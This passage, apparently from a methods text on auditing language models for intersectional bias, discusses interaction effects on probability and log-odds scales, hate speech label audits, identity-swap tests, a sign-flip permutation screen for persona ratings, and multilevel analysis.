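The gender gap is 10 percentage points among majority applicants and 11 among minority applicants, so it is one point larger in the minority group. Measured in log-odds, the gaps are 0.539 and 0.483, so the minority group's gap is smaller by 0.056. Both calculations are correct. With the other three rates unchanged, any rate for minority women between 40% and 42.4% gives an interaction that is positive in points and negative in log-odds.

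The reason is the shape of the logistic curve, which converts log-odds into probabilities and is steepest at 50%. A small step in log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times the step. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.21 at 30%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.01 at 1%. The step of 0.539 that takes 20% to 30% therefore takes 30% to 42.4%, a rise of 12.4 points. The observed rise of 11 points is larger than the 10 points among majority applicants but smaller than the 12.4 points that an equal step in log-odds would produce.

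With 1,000 prompts per cell, neither version of this interaction differs significantly from zero. The conflict can be worse when outcomes are rarer. With rates of 2%, 10%, 10% and 25% and the same sample size, the interaction is +7 points (3.6 standard errors above zero) on the probability scale and −0.60 (2.1 standard errors below zero) in log-odds, so an auditor could publish a significant result of either sign.

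Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds because of ceiling and floor effects. If a model approves 95% of white men, there is little room to favour anyone else, so a gap in percentage points will look small however strong the preference. But log-odds also magnify tiny differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Jev reports probabilities in steps of one point, so near 100% even a one-step change counts as a large effect.

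### Probabilities or odds

Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, argued that the interaction effect in such a model is not the coefficient on the product term and can have the opposite sign. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, define it as the change in the predicted probability when both variables change. For two dummies this is a double difference,

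F(b0 + b1 + b2 + b3) − F(b0 + b1) − F(b0 + b2) + F(b0),

where F converts log-odds into a probability. By this definition there can be an interaction even when b3 is zero, and the software's test of b3 does not test it. Ai and Norton found 72 articles in economics journals from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and judged that none had interpreted the coefficient correctly.

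In an audit with four cells, the double difference is the +1 point above. When the regression also contains other variables, such as the type of decision, the same coefficients give a different interaction at each baseline. With b1 = b2 = 0.539 and b3 = −0.056, the interaction is +1.0 point for a decision where majority men have a 20% chance of "yes" and −3.4 points for one where they have a 70% chance. The average, −1.2 points, does not match the interaction for either decision. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) cites the econometrician William Greene for this objection to averaging and for the suggestion to plot the whole range instead.

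Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, replied that the product term answers a different question, about odds, and answers it correctly. His example is a survey of American women that records whether they have a college degree and a "high" occupation. A degree multiplies the odds of such a job by 2.47 for white women and by 3.65 for Black women. It raises the odds by 0.47 for white women and by only 0.36 for Black women, because Black women without a degree start from odds of 0.14 and white women from 0.32. Buis would choose between the two measures according to whether the researcher wants to adjust for those different starting points. (The product term isn't significant in his data. Converted to probabilities, the gains from a degree are 19.9 points for white women and 21.1 for Black women, so odds and probabilities can disagree even when neither involves a ratio.)

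Norton later moved towards a compromise. Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, complain that researchers were citing Buis as an excuse to report odds ratios alone. Their example has rates of 5%, 10%, 10% and 19%, which give an interaction of +4 percentage points in probabilities, none in odds ratios, and a negative one in ratios of probabilities. They recommend reporting both the probability and the ratio version unless there is a strong theoretical reason for choosing one. They also warn that the size of an odds ratio changes when the analyst adds other variables to the model, so odds ratios from audits with different controls are hard to compare.

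### Why the test needs a product term

An interaction in percentage points can exist when b3 is zero, but calculating the double difference from a model without the product term biases researchers towards finding one, sometimes heavily. Rainey (2015) showed this with algebra and simulations in *Compression and Conditional Effects*. Some political scientists had recommended leaving the term out where they expected interaction only from compression, the flattening of the curve near 0% and 100%.

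The original fraud-check audit shows why. Its observed rates have an interaction of −10 percentage points, but the rates fitted without a product term have one of about +0.5 points. The positive sign comes entirely from the logistic curve, because a logistic regression without a product term always gives a positive interaction in percentage points when both effects are positive and every fitted rate is below 50%.

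The course slides *Interaction* give a similar example with voting data on 2,000 people. The estimated interaction between education and income is −2.5 points (p < 0.001) in the model without a product term and −1.3 points (p = 0.90) in the model with one. The first p-value relies on a printed standard error of about one billionth, which can't be right for a sample of that size, but the difference between the two estimates does not depend on it.

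Rainey concedes in the *Online Appendix for "Compression and Conditional Effects"* that adding the interaction term makes a real compression interaction harder to detect. He accepts this because a test's power matters only once its false positive rate is low. According to Simonsohn, fitting a linear regression to the yes-or-no answers hides the problem rather than avoiding it.

### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

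Ding calls an interaction removable if transforming the outcome makes it disappear. In his simulation, the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two variables and some noise. The estimated interaction is near zero in a regression on the logarithm (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.031) but very strong in a regression on the outcome itself (7.4, with a standard error of 0.65).

In a two-by-two audit, if the gender gap has the same direction in both ethnic groups and the ethnicity gap has the same direction for both genders, then some increasing transformation of the rates makes the interaction zero. That transformation need not be the log-odds or any other familiar scale, but its existence means that the claim that the effects fail to add up depends on the choice of scale. The rates of 20%, 30%, 30% and 41% meet both conditions.

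If a gap reverses direction between groups, or exists in one group and not the other, no increasing transformation can remove the interaction, because equal rates stay equal and higher rates stay higher. The original fraud-check audit found an interaction of this kind, since its gender gap vanished among minority applicants. The average GPT-3.5 résumé scores also show one, since their race gap reversed between men and women. An auditor who finds a reversal can report an interaction without defending a scale, but one who finds only that a gap is larger in one group has to say on which scale it is larger.

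### Choosing a scale from the harm

Simonsohn would choose the scale based on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a school texts parents about missed homework. If the researcher wants to know how many students get an A, the probability scale is the right one, since the ceiling is real and students who would have got an A anyway can't gain. If grades only stand in for how involved the students are, the ceiling is a flaw in the measurement, and the logistic coefficient is more informative.

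Percentage points are useful in audits because they show how many more people are harmed. For wrongful fraud checks, an interaction of +1 percentage point means that ten more of every thousand minority women are flagged than the separate race and gender gaps predict. Log-odds are better for comparing the strength of a preference across decisions with very different approval rates. They also help with rare harms, where a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is only 0.2 percentage points but triples a person's risk.

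The *Interaction* slides conclude that there is "no good default", because theories are seldom precise enough to favour one scale. They suggest presenting results as probabilities unless there is a very good reason not to. Printing the predicted rate for each cell largely resolves the choice, since readers can calculate the interaction on any scale from the four rates. In an audit of many decisions, however, the auditor should publish both the average probability and the average log-odds for every cell, because an average of 70 log-odds values is not the log-odds of the average probability.

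### Thresholds and top answers

An application that acts on the top answer turns any probability above 50% into a "yes" and any below it into a "no". A woman whose log-odds are 0.1 higher than a man's gets a different decision only if his probability is between 47.5% and 50%. In Havinga's test, replacing the man with a woman changed between 34 and 110 of each model's 3,150 top answers, or 1% to 3.5%. Individual changes in Jev's answers are hard to interpret, because sending it identical requests a second time changed 1.4% of its answers.

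A threshold can also create an interaction where the probabilities have none. Suppose being a woman and being from a minority each add 0.1 to the log-odds of getting a loan, with no interaction. The table shows three applications that differ only in strength, with the probability of "yes" in brackets.

| Application | Majority man | Majority woman | Minority man | Minority woman | Interaction in decisions |
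| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the line | no (46%) | no (49%) | no (49%) | yes (51%) | +100 points |
| Closer to the line | no (49%) | yes (51%) | yes (51%) | yes (54%) | −100 points |
| Strong | yes (73%) | yes (75%) | yes (75%) | yes (77%) | 0 |

Over many applications these extremes partly cancel. The remainder depends on how many cases lie just below the threshold and how many just above it, so it reflects the applicants as much as the model. The same model can therefore show a positive interaction at one bank and a negative one at another.

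When a model slightly favors the same option in nearly every case, its top answers show a much stronger preference than its probabilities do. Havinga also asked the models to guess a child's gender from phrases that gave no clue. In the choice between "girl" and "boy", clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but ranked it higher 89% of the time. An audit of the probabilities alone would therefore understate the preference that users see in the answers.

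Some makers advise acting only on confident answers, and TypeSafe gives an example floor of 75% probability for yes-or-no questions. Among the decisions that changed with the person's gender, only one pair had both answers above that floor, so applying it would send almost all such cases to human review or some other fallback. The floor worked less well on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, when the text gave no evidence for either person. For granite-switch, it kept 212 of the 347 answers that named a person, and the share that matched the stereotype rose from 76% to 85% because stereotyped answers were more often confident. For d1, the smallest model, the share fell from 72% to 67%.

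Havinga concludes that an audit should test the deployed version of a model at the threshold its application uses. For an intersectional audit, that means publishing the share of final decisions in each cell that are yes beside the cell's average probability, and calculating the interaction from each.

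## Hate speech labels and attributes inferred from text

The auditors of GPT-2, résumé scorers and decision models wrote an identity into each input. Social media posts already have authors, and auditors often have to infer their identities from the text. Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, fitted a logistic regression with a race-gender interaction to data of this kind. They studied the human labels that developers use to train hate speech detectors, so any bias they found could pass into the detectors.

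### Race, gender and party from the words of a tweet

The tweets came from a public dataset by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues. It combines a random sample with negative-toned tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced hate speech lexicon. Crowdworkers labeled the tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. "Abusive" meant strongly rude or hurtful language with profanity, and "hateful" meant hatred of a targeted person or group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that 4,965 of the 99,996 tweets were hateful and 27,150 were abusive. Kim and colleagues removed 8,045 duplicates, which left 91,951 tweets.

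The dataset does not identify who wrote the tweets. For race, Kim and colleagues used an existing model trained on 59.2 million geolocated tweets and census data to recognize language typical of Black and white areas. For gender and party, they trained their own classifiers on two other public collections of tweets. The best version was 69% accurate for men, 73% for women and 73% for party. These figures come from held-out parts of the same collections, and the party collection covered the 2018 congressional election, so accuracy on everyday tweets may be lower. The paper gives no accuracy for race. Kim and colleagues stress that they classified language, not people, so a tweet counts as "African American male" if its wording is closer to that group's usual wording than to any other group's.

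### The two regressions

Kim and colleagues fitted two models for each label, abusive and hateful. The first included race, gender and their product, so it was saturated. The second added party and a race-party product, giving six coefficients for eight cells, under the assumption that gender and party do not interact.

African American language features raised the likelihood of an "abusive" label by up to 3.7 times, and gender made little difference. Race and gender interacted for the "hateful" label. African American male features raised its likelihood by up to 77%, while tweets classified as African American female were only slightly more likely to be labeled hateful than tweets classified as white. Both patterns held when the model included party.

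The paper shows its estimates in a chart, without a table of coefficients or predicted probabilities. It calls them "likelihoods" calculated from the logistic regression, but they are probably odds ratios. If 25% of white tweets were abusive, an odds ratio of 3.7 would imply 55% for African American tweets, or 2.2 times the rate. For a label with a 5% base rate, an odds ratio of 1.77 implies 8.5%, or 1.7 times the rate. The abstract compares African American male tweets with all the others, which should give nearly the same result as the interaction term because the other three groups had similar rates of hateful labels.

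*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis et al., 2022) examined classifier predictions as well as labels. Annotators had disproportionately marked tweets as hateful or offensive when they were in African American English, masculine, or both. BERT-based models reproduced this pattern. Balancing the training data by these attributes made the models fairer by gender but not by race. The study reports percentages and fits no regression, and separate effects of dialect and masculine language could produce the same pattern without an interaction.

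Fitzsimons (2022), in *Intersectional Identities and Machine Learning*, worked in the reverse direction, examining which race and gender a language model predicts for tweets tagged as abusive, hateful or spam. Language consistent with white identity was the most likely to be classed as normal. Reversing the direction does not change the interaction in a saturated logistic regression, where predicting the label from race, gender and their product gives the same product coefficient as predicting race from the label, gender and their product.

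### Words that cause both the identity and the label

When a classifier infers an author's identity from a tweet, the same words can push the tweet towards "Black" or "male" and also towards "hateful". Rap lyrics, for example, could push it towards all three labels, whoever posts them. The wording is then a confounder, and the regression would show an interaction even if no annotator had any idea of the author's race or gender. This problem doesn't arise when an auditor assigns the identities, because topic and slang are then the same for every group.

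Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, measured part of this for race. They trained classifiers on five labelled datasets, including the one Kim and colleagues used, and ran them on tweets by people whose language was mostly typical of Black or of white areas. They then repeated the comparison among tweets containing a particular word. The table shows the predictions of the classifier trained on the dataset Kim and colleagues used.

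| Tweets compared | Hateful, Black-aligned | Hateful, white-aligned | Abusive, Black-aligned | Abusive, white-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 11.1% | 6.1% | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| With the n-word ending in "-a" | 91.2% | 93.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| With the b-word | 7.4% | 2.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |

Among tweets with either word, the classifier predicted one of the two labels more than 99% of the time for both groups, so the only remaining gap was in which label it chose. But the n-word variant appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Multiplying these frequencies by the prediction rates gives 2.05 and 0.14 percentage points, so this word accounts for about 1.9 points of the 5.0-point gap between the groups' "hateful" rates. Davidson and colleagues warn that the race model may use some of the same words to classify people as Black, which would inflate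 the gap further.

The gap is smaller when race is self-reported than when dialect is inferred from the text. Sap and colleagues trained another classifier on the same labels. It assigned the abusive class an average probability of 24.6% for tweets in African American English and 11.4% for tweets in white-aligned English, a ratio of 2.2. Among people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 10.8% for African American authors and 7.4% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5. The tweets come from different collections, which may explain some of the drop. The weak link between dialect and race also explains some of it, because a penalty on a dialect affects only the group members who write in it. The correlation between inferred dialect and reported race was only 0.21.

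Vocabulary can't fully explain the labels, because annotators also judge the same tweet differently when they know more about its author. Sap and colleagues asked workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them the author's likely dialect or race. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the average answer to whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 without this information to 0.44 with it. Comparing these groups of annotators doesn't require inferring an attribute. However, the experiment did not vary gender, and Kim and colleagues note that experimental evidence on the intersection of race and gender was still lacking.

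### How errors in two attributes change the interaction

Suppose annotators label 8% of tweets by Black men as hateful and 4% of tweets by everyone else. The four race-by-gender groups are the same size. A race classifier is right 90% of the time and a gender classifier 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the label. The auditor knows each author's race and gender only as the classifiers infer them.

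| Cell | True rate | Share of the inferred cell who are Black men | Rate in the inferred cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White women | 4% | 3% | 4.12% |
| White men | 4% | 7% | 4.28% |
| Black women | 4% | 27% | 5.08% |
| Black men | 8% | 63% | 6.52% |

Suppose race is inferred with 90% accuracy and gender with 70%, the groups are the same size, and the errors are unrelated. The average race effect in percentage points is then multiplied by 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and the average gender effect by 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The interaction is multiplied by both factors, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so it shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.28, and its odds ratio falls from 2.09 to 1.25. Its standard error stays about the same, so detecting it takes roughly ten times as many tweets (1/0.32² = 9.8).

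The errors also make Black women look slightly worse off than white authors, although their true rates are the same, because some men's tweets are counted as Black women's. Kim and colleagues found a small gap of this kind, which these errors could have produced.

Errors in inferred attributes can also create a false interaction. Suppose that gender has no effect, and that annotators label 4% of white authors' tweets and 8% of Black authors' tweets as hateful. If the race classifier is right 95% of the time for men but 75% for women, the rates for the inferred groups are 7.8% for Black men, 7.0% for Black women, 4.2% for white men and 5.0% for white women. The interaction has an odds ratio of 1.35, which is larger than what remained of the real interaction in the first example. Errors that depend on the label can do the same. If hostile words lead a gender classifier to predict "male", hateful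 tweets by women are counted as men's, which creates an interaction if it happens more often in one dialect than in another.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) demonstrated the problem with 448,000 news comments. Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labeled comments toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The researchers fitted a logistic regression of toxicity on likes, identity disclosure and their interaction. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but none with human labels. In logistic regressions and regressions with several predictors, random errors can do more than weaken a result, though many researchers assume otherwise. Of 48 published studies that the team reviewed, one corrected for such errors.

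Their own correction uses a sample with known true values to model the classifier's errors, and in the comments data a random sample of 10,000 human labels was enough. For tweets, that would mean asking a sample of authors for their race and gender. The correction helps only if the auditor wants to know about authors' actual identities. Annotators usually see just the text, so an auditor who wants to know whether they rate tweets more harshly when they sound Black and male should ask them how each tweet sounds.

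### The smallest group sets the precision

An auditor can write the same number of prompts for every cell, but the number of real posts in each cell depends on how much people post. Suppose a dataset has 90,000 tweets, with 40,000 each by white women and white men and 5,000 each by Black women and Black men, and 4% of the tweets in every cell are hateful. Adding the reciprocals of the eight counts of hateful and non-hateful tweets gives a variance of 0.0117 for the interaction estimate, or a standard error of 0.108. The two small cells contribute 89% of the variance. A balanced dataset would reach the same precision with about 36,000 tweets, while adding unlimited tweets by white users to this dataset would lower the standard error only to 0.102.

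An auditor should therefore report the number of hateful tweets in the smallest cell, which is 200 here. Discarding white tweets until the groups match makes the table look better but raises the standard error. Collecting more tweets from the small groups helps, unless the auditor finds them by searching for slurs, which would change the rate under study.

### Controls that help and controls that remove the effect

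The safest controls describe how a tweet got into the dataset and who labelled it. Founta and colleagues added tweets with Hatebase terms to their random sample, and a dialect that uses more of those terms will be over-represented among the added tweets. Including a dummy for the added tweets, or analysing only the random sample, removes this sampling distortion without removing any annotator bias. Davidson and colleagues point out that nearly half the workers who labelled this dataset were in Venezuela. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes earlier research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If workers received tweets at random, controlling for the annotator also leaves the race and gender effects intact, and an interaction with the annotator's beliefs could show where those effects come from.

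Whether to control for words and topics is harder to decide. Controlling for the n-word variant tests whether two tweets with the same slur get the same label, but it also removes any bias that works through that word, for instance because annotators treat an in-group greeting as an insult. An auditor can report the gap with the control to measure equal treatment of similar text, and without it to measure the total burden on a group.

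Kim and colleagues controlled for party affiliation because annotators might dislike a tweet's politics, but race also influences party in the United States, so the control can remove part of the race effect. Their party variable was also wrong about a quarter of the time, which leaves much of the original confounding in place. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that the pattern remained after they added this control.

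### Swapping the identity term in a fixed text

The alternative is to fix the text and change only the identity. Wang and Song did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026) with four current language models, using 421 sentence templates from the HateCheck benchmark. Each template appears with seven target groups, including women, Black people and immigrants. For each group, they measured the error rate minus the average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates.

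This design shows how much of a raw gap comes from confounding. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences contained reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes for only some groups. The gap in missed hate speech remained on identical templates. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

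Changing only the group named in a sentence can still change its meaning. "Women like you" can express dislike of one person more easily than "trans people like you", and the models' explanations for the hate speech they missed often described it as dislike of an individual. Wang and Song interpret this as a double standard. Wording may explain some misses, but Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about the group.

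Their test varies one identity at a time, so it cannot estimate an interaction. *HInter* (2025) changed two attributes at once and found that 16.62% of the errors this exposed did not occur when either attribute was changed alone. Some of these may be threshold effects, like the loan decision that changed only for the minority woman.

The identities in HateCheck are also those of the people attacked, whereas Kim and colleagues studied the writers. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) comes closer to studying writers, using 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities judged whether each use was reclaimed, assuming that the author belonged to the group. Four moderation systems and four general models, mostly from around 2024, agreed poorly with these judgments. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where it was at or below chance for nearly every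 system, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. The audit has no race-gender cell because each slur stands for a single attribute. It also has the same confounding as the tweets, because the three words differ in much besides the community that reclaimed them.

An auditor can rewrite a text in another dialect to vary the author and keep the content. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared such pairs, and six open models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Rewriting can alter the meaning, so the audit used a measure that separates model bias from changes in translation. Audits of speech models can avoid rewriting by using different voices. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned voices with six English accents and two gender presentations, had them speak the same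 words to three speech models, and scored the replies. Replies to Eastern European accents were less helpful, particularly when the voice sounded female. Because the words are the same, a product term could test whether the accent gap depends on gender presentation without controls for topic or slang.

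## Testing 738 pairs of identities on Indian personas

An audit of gender and ethnicity involves one or a few interactions, but crossing more attributes soon produces hundreds of cells. An auditor who searches all of them needs a sound baseline for each combination and protection against chance findings. Rahul and colleagues worked on both problems in a November 2026 audit of how language models describe people in India, where caste and religion matter as well as gender and class. They first showed that a rule common in such audits flags many combinations whose attributes have only additive effects.

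The audit uses 10,000 fictitious people, or personas. Each has a gender identity, an age group, a sexual orientation, an economic class, a religion and a caste or community. The researchers assigned these attributes independently, except that the religion had to be one in which the caste occurs. The six attributes have 55 values in total, which form 971 pairs across different attributes. The audit tests 738 of these pairs, leaving out the 186 pairs of caste and religion and 47 pairs of caste and class that have fewer than 50 personas.

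Each persona appears in one of 50 short scenes, such as a queue at a public office, with one sentence for each attribute. A model then rates the persona on 82 questionnaire items, one per prompt. It rates items such as "This person is the life of the party" with a whole number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ratings add up to scores for nine traits, including extraversion, anxiety and depression. Thirteen open models and one closed model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated every persona. The open models have at most 24 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

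The regressions in this audit are linear, like those for the résumé scores, so their coefficients are in points or standard deviations.

### Worse than each part

Many audits call a bias intersectional if a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. Two independent biases can meet this criterion, even though it seems to match the idea of a harm greater than its parts.

Suppose a model rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. Relative to a Hindu man, a Hindu woman is 3 points away and a Muslim man is 4 points away. If the two effects add, a Muslim woman has both differences, so her distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This is larger than either of the other distances, so the rule flags her even though the interaction is zero.

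The rule is also more sensitive to some real interactions than to others. An interaction of 1.5 points in the same direction as the combined shift raises the distance from 5 to 6.5, while one of the same size at a right angle to that shift raises it only to √(25 + 2.25) ≈ 5.2. If being Muslim lowered anxiety by four points instead, the two effects would nearly cancel and leave a Muslim woman one point from the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points could then bring her to 2.5 at most, and the rule would not detect it because a Muslim man would be 4 points away.

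Rahul and colleagues prove exactly when additive effects satisfy the rule. They measure distances from the average persona, so each attribute value has a shift, the difference between its average ratings and everyone's. Call the larger shift u and the smaller one v. Without an interaction, the combination is at u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2(u·v),

where u·v is the dot product. The combination is further out than either part whenever the right-hand side is positive. For two shifts of equal length, this happens at any angle below 120 degrees. With a single outcome, such as a fraud check, two biases in the same direction always satisfy the rule. It would therefore flag the chatbot that checked 20%, 30%, 30% and 42.4% of the four groups, whose interaction was zero.

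### Distance from the additive prediction

The remedy replaces the comparison with each part by a comparison with the sum. The researchers call it Addis, short for Additive Intersectional Screen, and its first step is a linear regression on all 10,000 personas:

rating = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

The regression has a coefficient for every value of every attribute and no product terms. It includes all six attributes even when the test concerns only two. If class were left out, for example, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a cell that happened to contain more poor personas than usual.

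A persona's residual is the difference between its actual and predicted ratings. It includes any interaction between two attributes, because an additive model has no interaction terms. The second step averages the residuals for each trait over all the personas in a cell and takes the length of the resulting vector. This distance is zero, apart from noise, if the cell matches its additive prediction, and an interaction of a given size adds the same distance whatever its direction.

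With one outcome and two attributes of two values each, the distance equals the size of the interaction under −1 and +1 coding. For the GPT-3.5 résumé scores, that was 0.115. The distance doesn't depend on a reference group, but it has no sign, so an auditor has to go back to the average residuals to learn which traits shifted and in which direction.

### Flipping signs to build a null

Even without any interaction, a cell's average residual can differ from zero by chance, so the auditor has to know how large these chance differences get. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the data many times and recomputing the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

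What the test can show depends on which effects the shuffling removes. Some audits shuffle the identity labels, so that each persona keeps its ratings but gets another persona's identities. This removes the interaction, but it also removes the separate effects of gender, religion and the other identities. In the example above, shuffled data would place women, Muslims and Muslim women all close to the average. Muslim women's extra distance from the average in the real data would then look extraordinary, although separate gender and religion biases explain it.

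Addis uses a method based on work by the statisticians David Freedman and David Lane. It keeps each persona's predicted ratings, randomly flips the sign of its residual, and adds the two together. The separate effects remain because they are in the predictions. An interaction shifts the residuals in its cell in the same direction, so flipping about half of them cancels it.

The test gets a p-value by flipping the signs of the residuals, which are the differences between the actual ratings and the additive model's predictions. As an invented example, suppose the model underestimates the anxiety ratings of four personas in a cell by 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, an average of 2. The four residuals have 16 possible sign combinations, and only two of them, all plus and all minus, give an average as far from zero as 2. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 12.5%. With ten personas whose residuals all had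 the same sign, it would be 2/1,024. The real test flips signs at random for all 10,000 personas at once, refits the additive model, recomputes the distance for every cell, and repeats this 2,000 times.

### One threshold for all the cells

If there were no true interactions, 738 tests at the 5% level would produce about 37 false positives. The probability of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, would be close to 100%. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. Each cell would then need a p-value below 0.00007, which means an estimate about four standard errors from zero.

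Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, and these overlap heavily because one persona can belong to as many as 14 cells. Addis accounts for the overlap by recording the largest result across all cells in each of the 2,000 sign-flipped datasets. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed, so if there were no real effects, the chance of any of the 738 cells passing it would be about 5%.

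The cells must first be put on a common scale. The average for a cell of 50 personas is about four times as noisy as the average for a cell of 800, so the small cells would otherwise set the threshold for all of them. For each distance, Addis subtracts the average over the null datasets and divides by the standard deviation, including the observed value in both calculations.

The remaining assumptions are that the residuals are independent and that each is as likely to be positive as negative. Residuals for personas in the same scene may not be independent, because the scene itself affects the ratings. In simulations that ignored the scenes, the family-wise error rate reached 23.5% for one model. Adding a term for each scene to the regression lowered the rate to between 3.5% and 9%.

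### Data with known interactions

The true interactions in a language model are unknown, so Rahul and colleagues built datasets with known ones. They started from real ratings by Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B. For each persona, they added the overall average to the shifts for its six attribute values, then added the difference between that sum and the real rating, with a random sign. These datasets have realistic separate effects and noise but no interactions, so every flag is a false positive. In other datasets, they planted interactions by shifting the ratings of all personas in chosen cells by a known amount.

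The table compares the methods on nine-trait scores. Recall is the share of planted interactions that a method finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Each planted interaction was as large as one standard deviation of the residuals.

| Measure | Null | Datasets with a false flag | False cells per dataset | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse than each part | Shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 0.06 |
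| Worse than each part | Flipped signs | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| Distance from the sum (Addis) | Flipped signs | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 0.99 |

The first two rows show two different faults of the common rule. Shuffling the labels causes its false positives, and a null that keeps the separate effects removes them. Its misses come from the rule itself and remain after this repair. When the planted interaction was 0.4 standard deviations and at a right angle to the cell's shift, the repaired rule never found it, while Addis found it 53% of the time. When the interaction pointed along the shift, the two found it at similar rates, 43% and 38%. With nine traits, most directions are close to a right angle to the shift, so the repaired rule misses the more common kind of interaction.

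The 84.4% overstates how well Addis performs, because the planted pattern copied cells that Addis had already flagged in real data. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge this and partly address it with runs that used randomly chosen cells. With five random cells, recall was 95% for interactions of one standard deviation, 52% for half a standard deviation and 2% for a fifth. An unflagged cell may therefore still have a modest interaction.

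### One regression per question

The usual alternative is to test one outcome at a time, as Kirk and colleagues did with GPT-2's occupations. Here that means a linear regression for each questionnaire item, with an interaction term for each cell. This gives up to 82 × 738 = 60,516 interactions to test, so an estimate must be about 4.9 standard errors from zero to pass a Bonferroni correction.

With classical standard errors, this method produced at least one false positive in every item-level dataset and in 36% of the datasets with trait scores. This happened despite the correction for multiple testing, so the standard errors must have been too small.

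A classical standard error assumes that ratings vary by the same amount in every cell. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 in a cell of 50 personas and 1 among the other 9,950. The formula gives a pooled standard deviation of about 1.01, almost entirely from the larger group. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 0.14, but the correct value is √(4/50 + 1/9,950) = 0.28. An estimate that appears to be 4.9 standard errors from zero is really about 2.5 from zero. At that threshold, the test should give a false positive about once in a million tries, but here it would give one more than once in a hundred, and the test is run 60,516 times.

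Robust standard errors remove the assumption of equal variance by using each observation's own residual instead of a pooled estimate. The version in this benchmark, HC3, also enlarges the residuals of observations that strongly influence the fitted line. It cut the share of datasets with a false positive to 3.3% at the item level and 9.3% for trait scores, about as good as Addis. Unequal variance becomes a problem when an auditor analyzes scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. A saturated logistic regression on decisions doesn't need this correction if the answers are independent, because the variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p) and the model already has a separate p for each cell.

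Item-by-item regression is also better at finding narrow effects. When a planted interaction affected only one item, regression with robust standard errors found 97% of the cells, compared with 53% for Addis, which dilutes a single item's effect among many items. However, the regression's precision was only 0.53, against 0.98 for Addis. For an audit with a single outcome, such as a hiring score, the ordinary product term with robust standard errors is enough if the auditor corrects for the number of cells.

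### MAIHDA, the multilevel alternative

When there are many cells, epidemiologists often use a different method, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It treats each combination of identities as a group that people belong to, like a school or a neighbourhood, and estimates how much these groups differ. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood sugar data for 33,000 people. Sex, race, education, income and age divide them into 384 groups, called strata.

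The analysis has two steps. The first model has no explanatory variables:

y = b0 + u + e

Here u is the stratum's difference from the overall average and e is the person's difference from the stratum's average. The model assumes that both follow normal distributions and estimates their variances. In the example, the variance between strata is 9.33 and the variance between individuals is 90.26, so the strata account for 9.33/(9.33 + 90.26) = 9.4% of the total variance.

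The second model adds dummies for sex, race, education, income and age, but no product terms. Now u is the difference between a stratum and its additive prediction, which is the interaction for that stratum. The variance between strata falls from 9.33 to 0.80, so the separate effects explain 91.4% of it and interactions account for the other 8.6%. Most published applications find an additive share between 60% and 95%, according to *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025).

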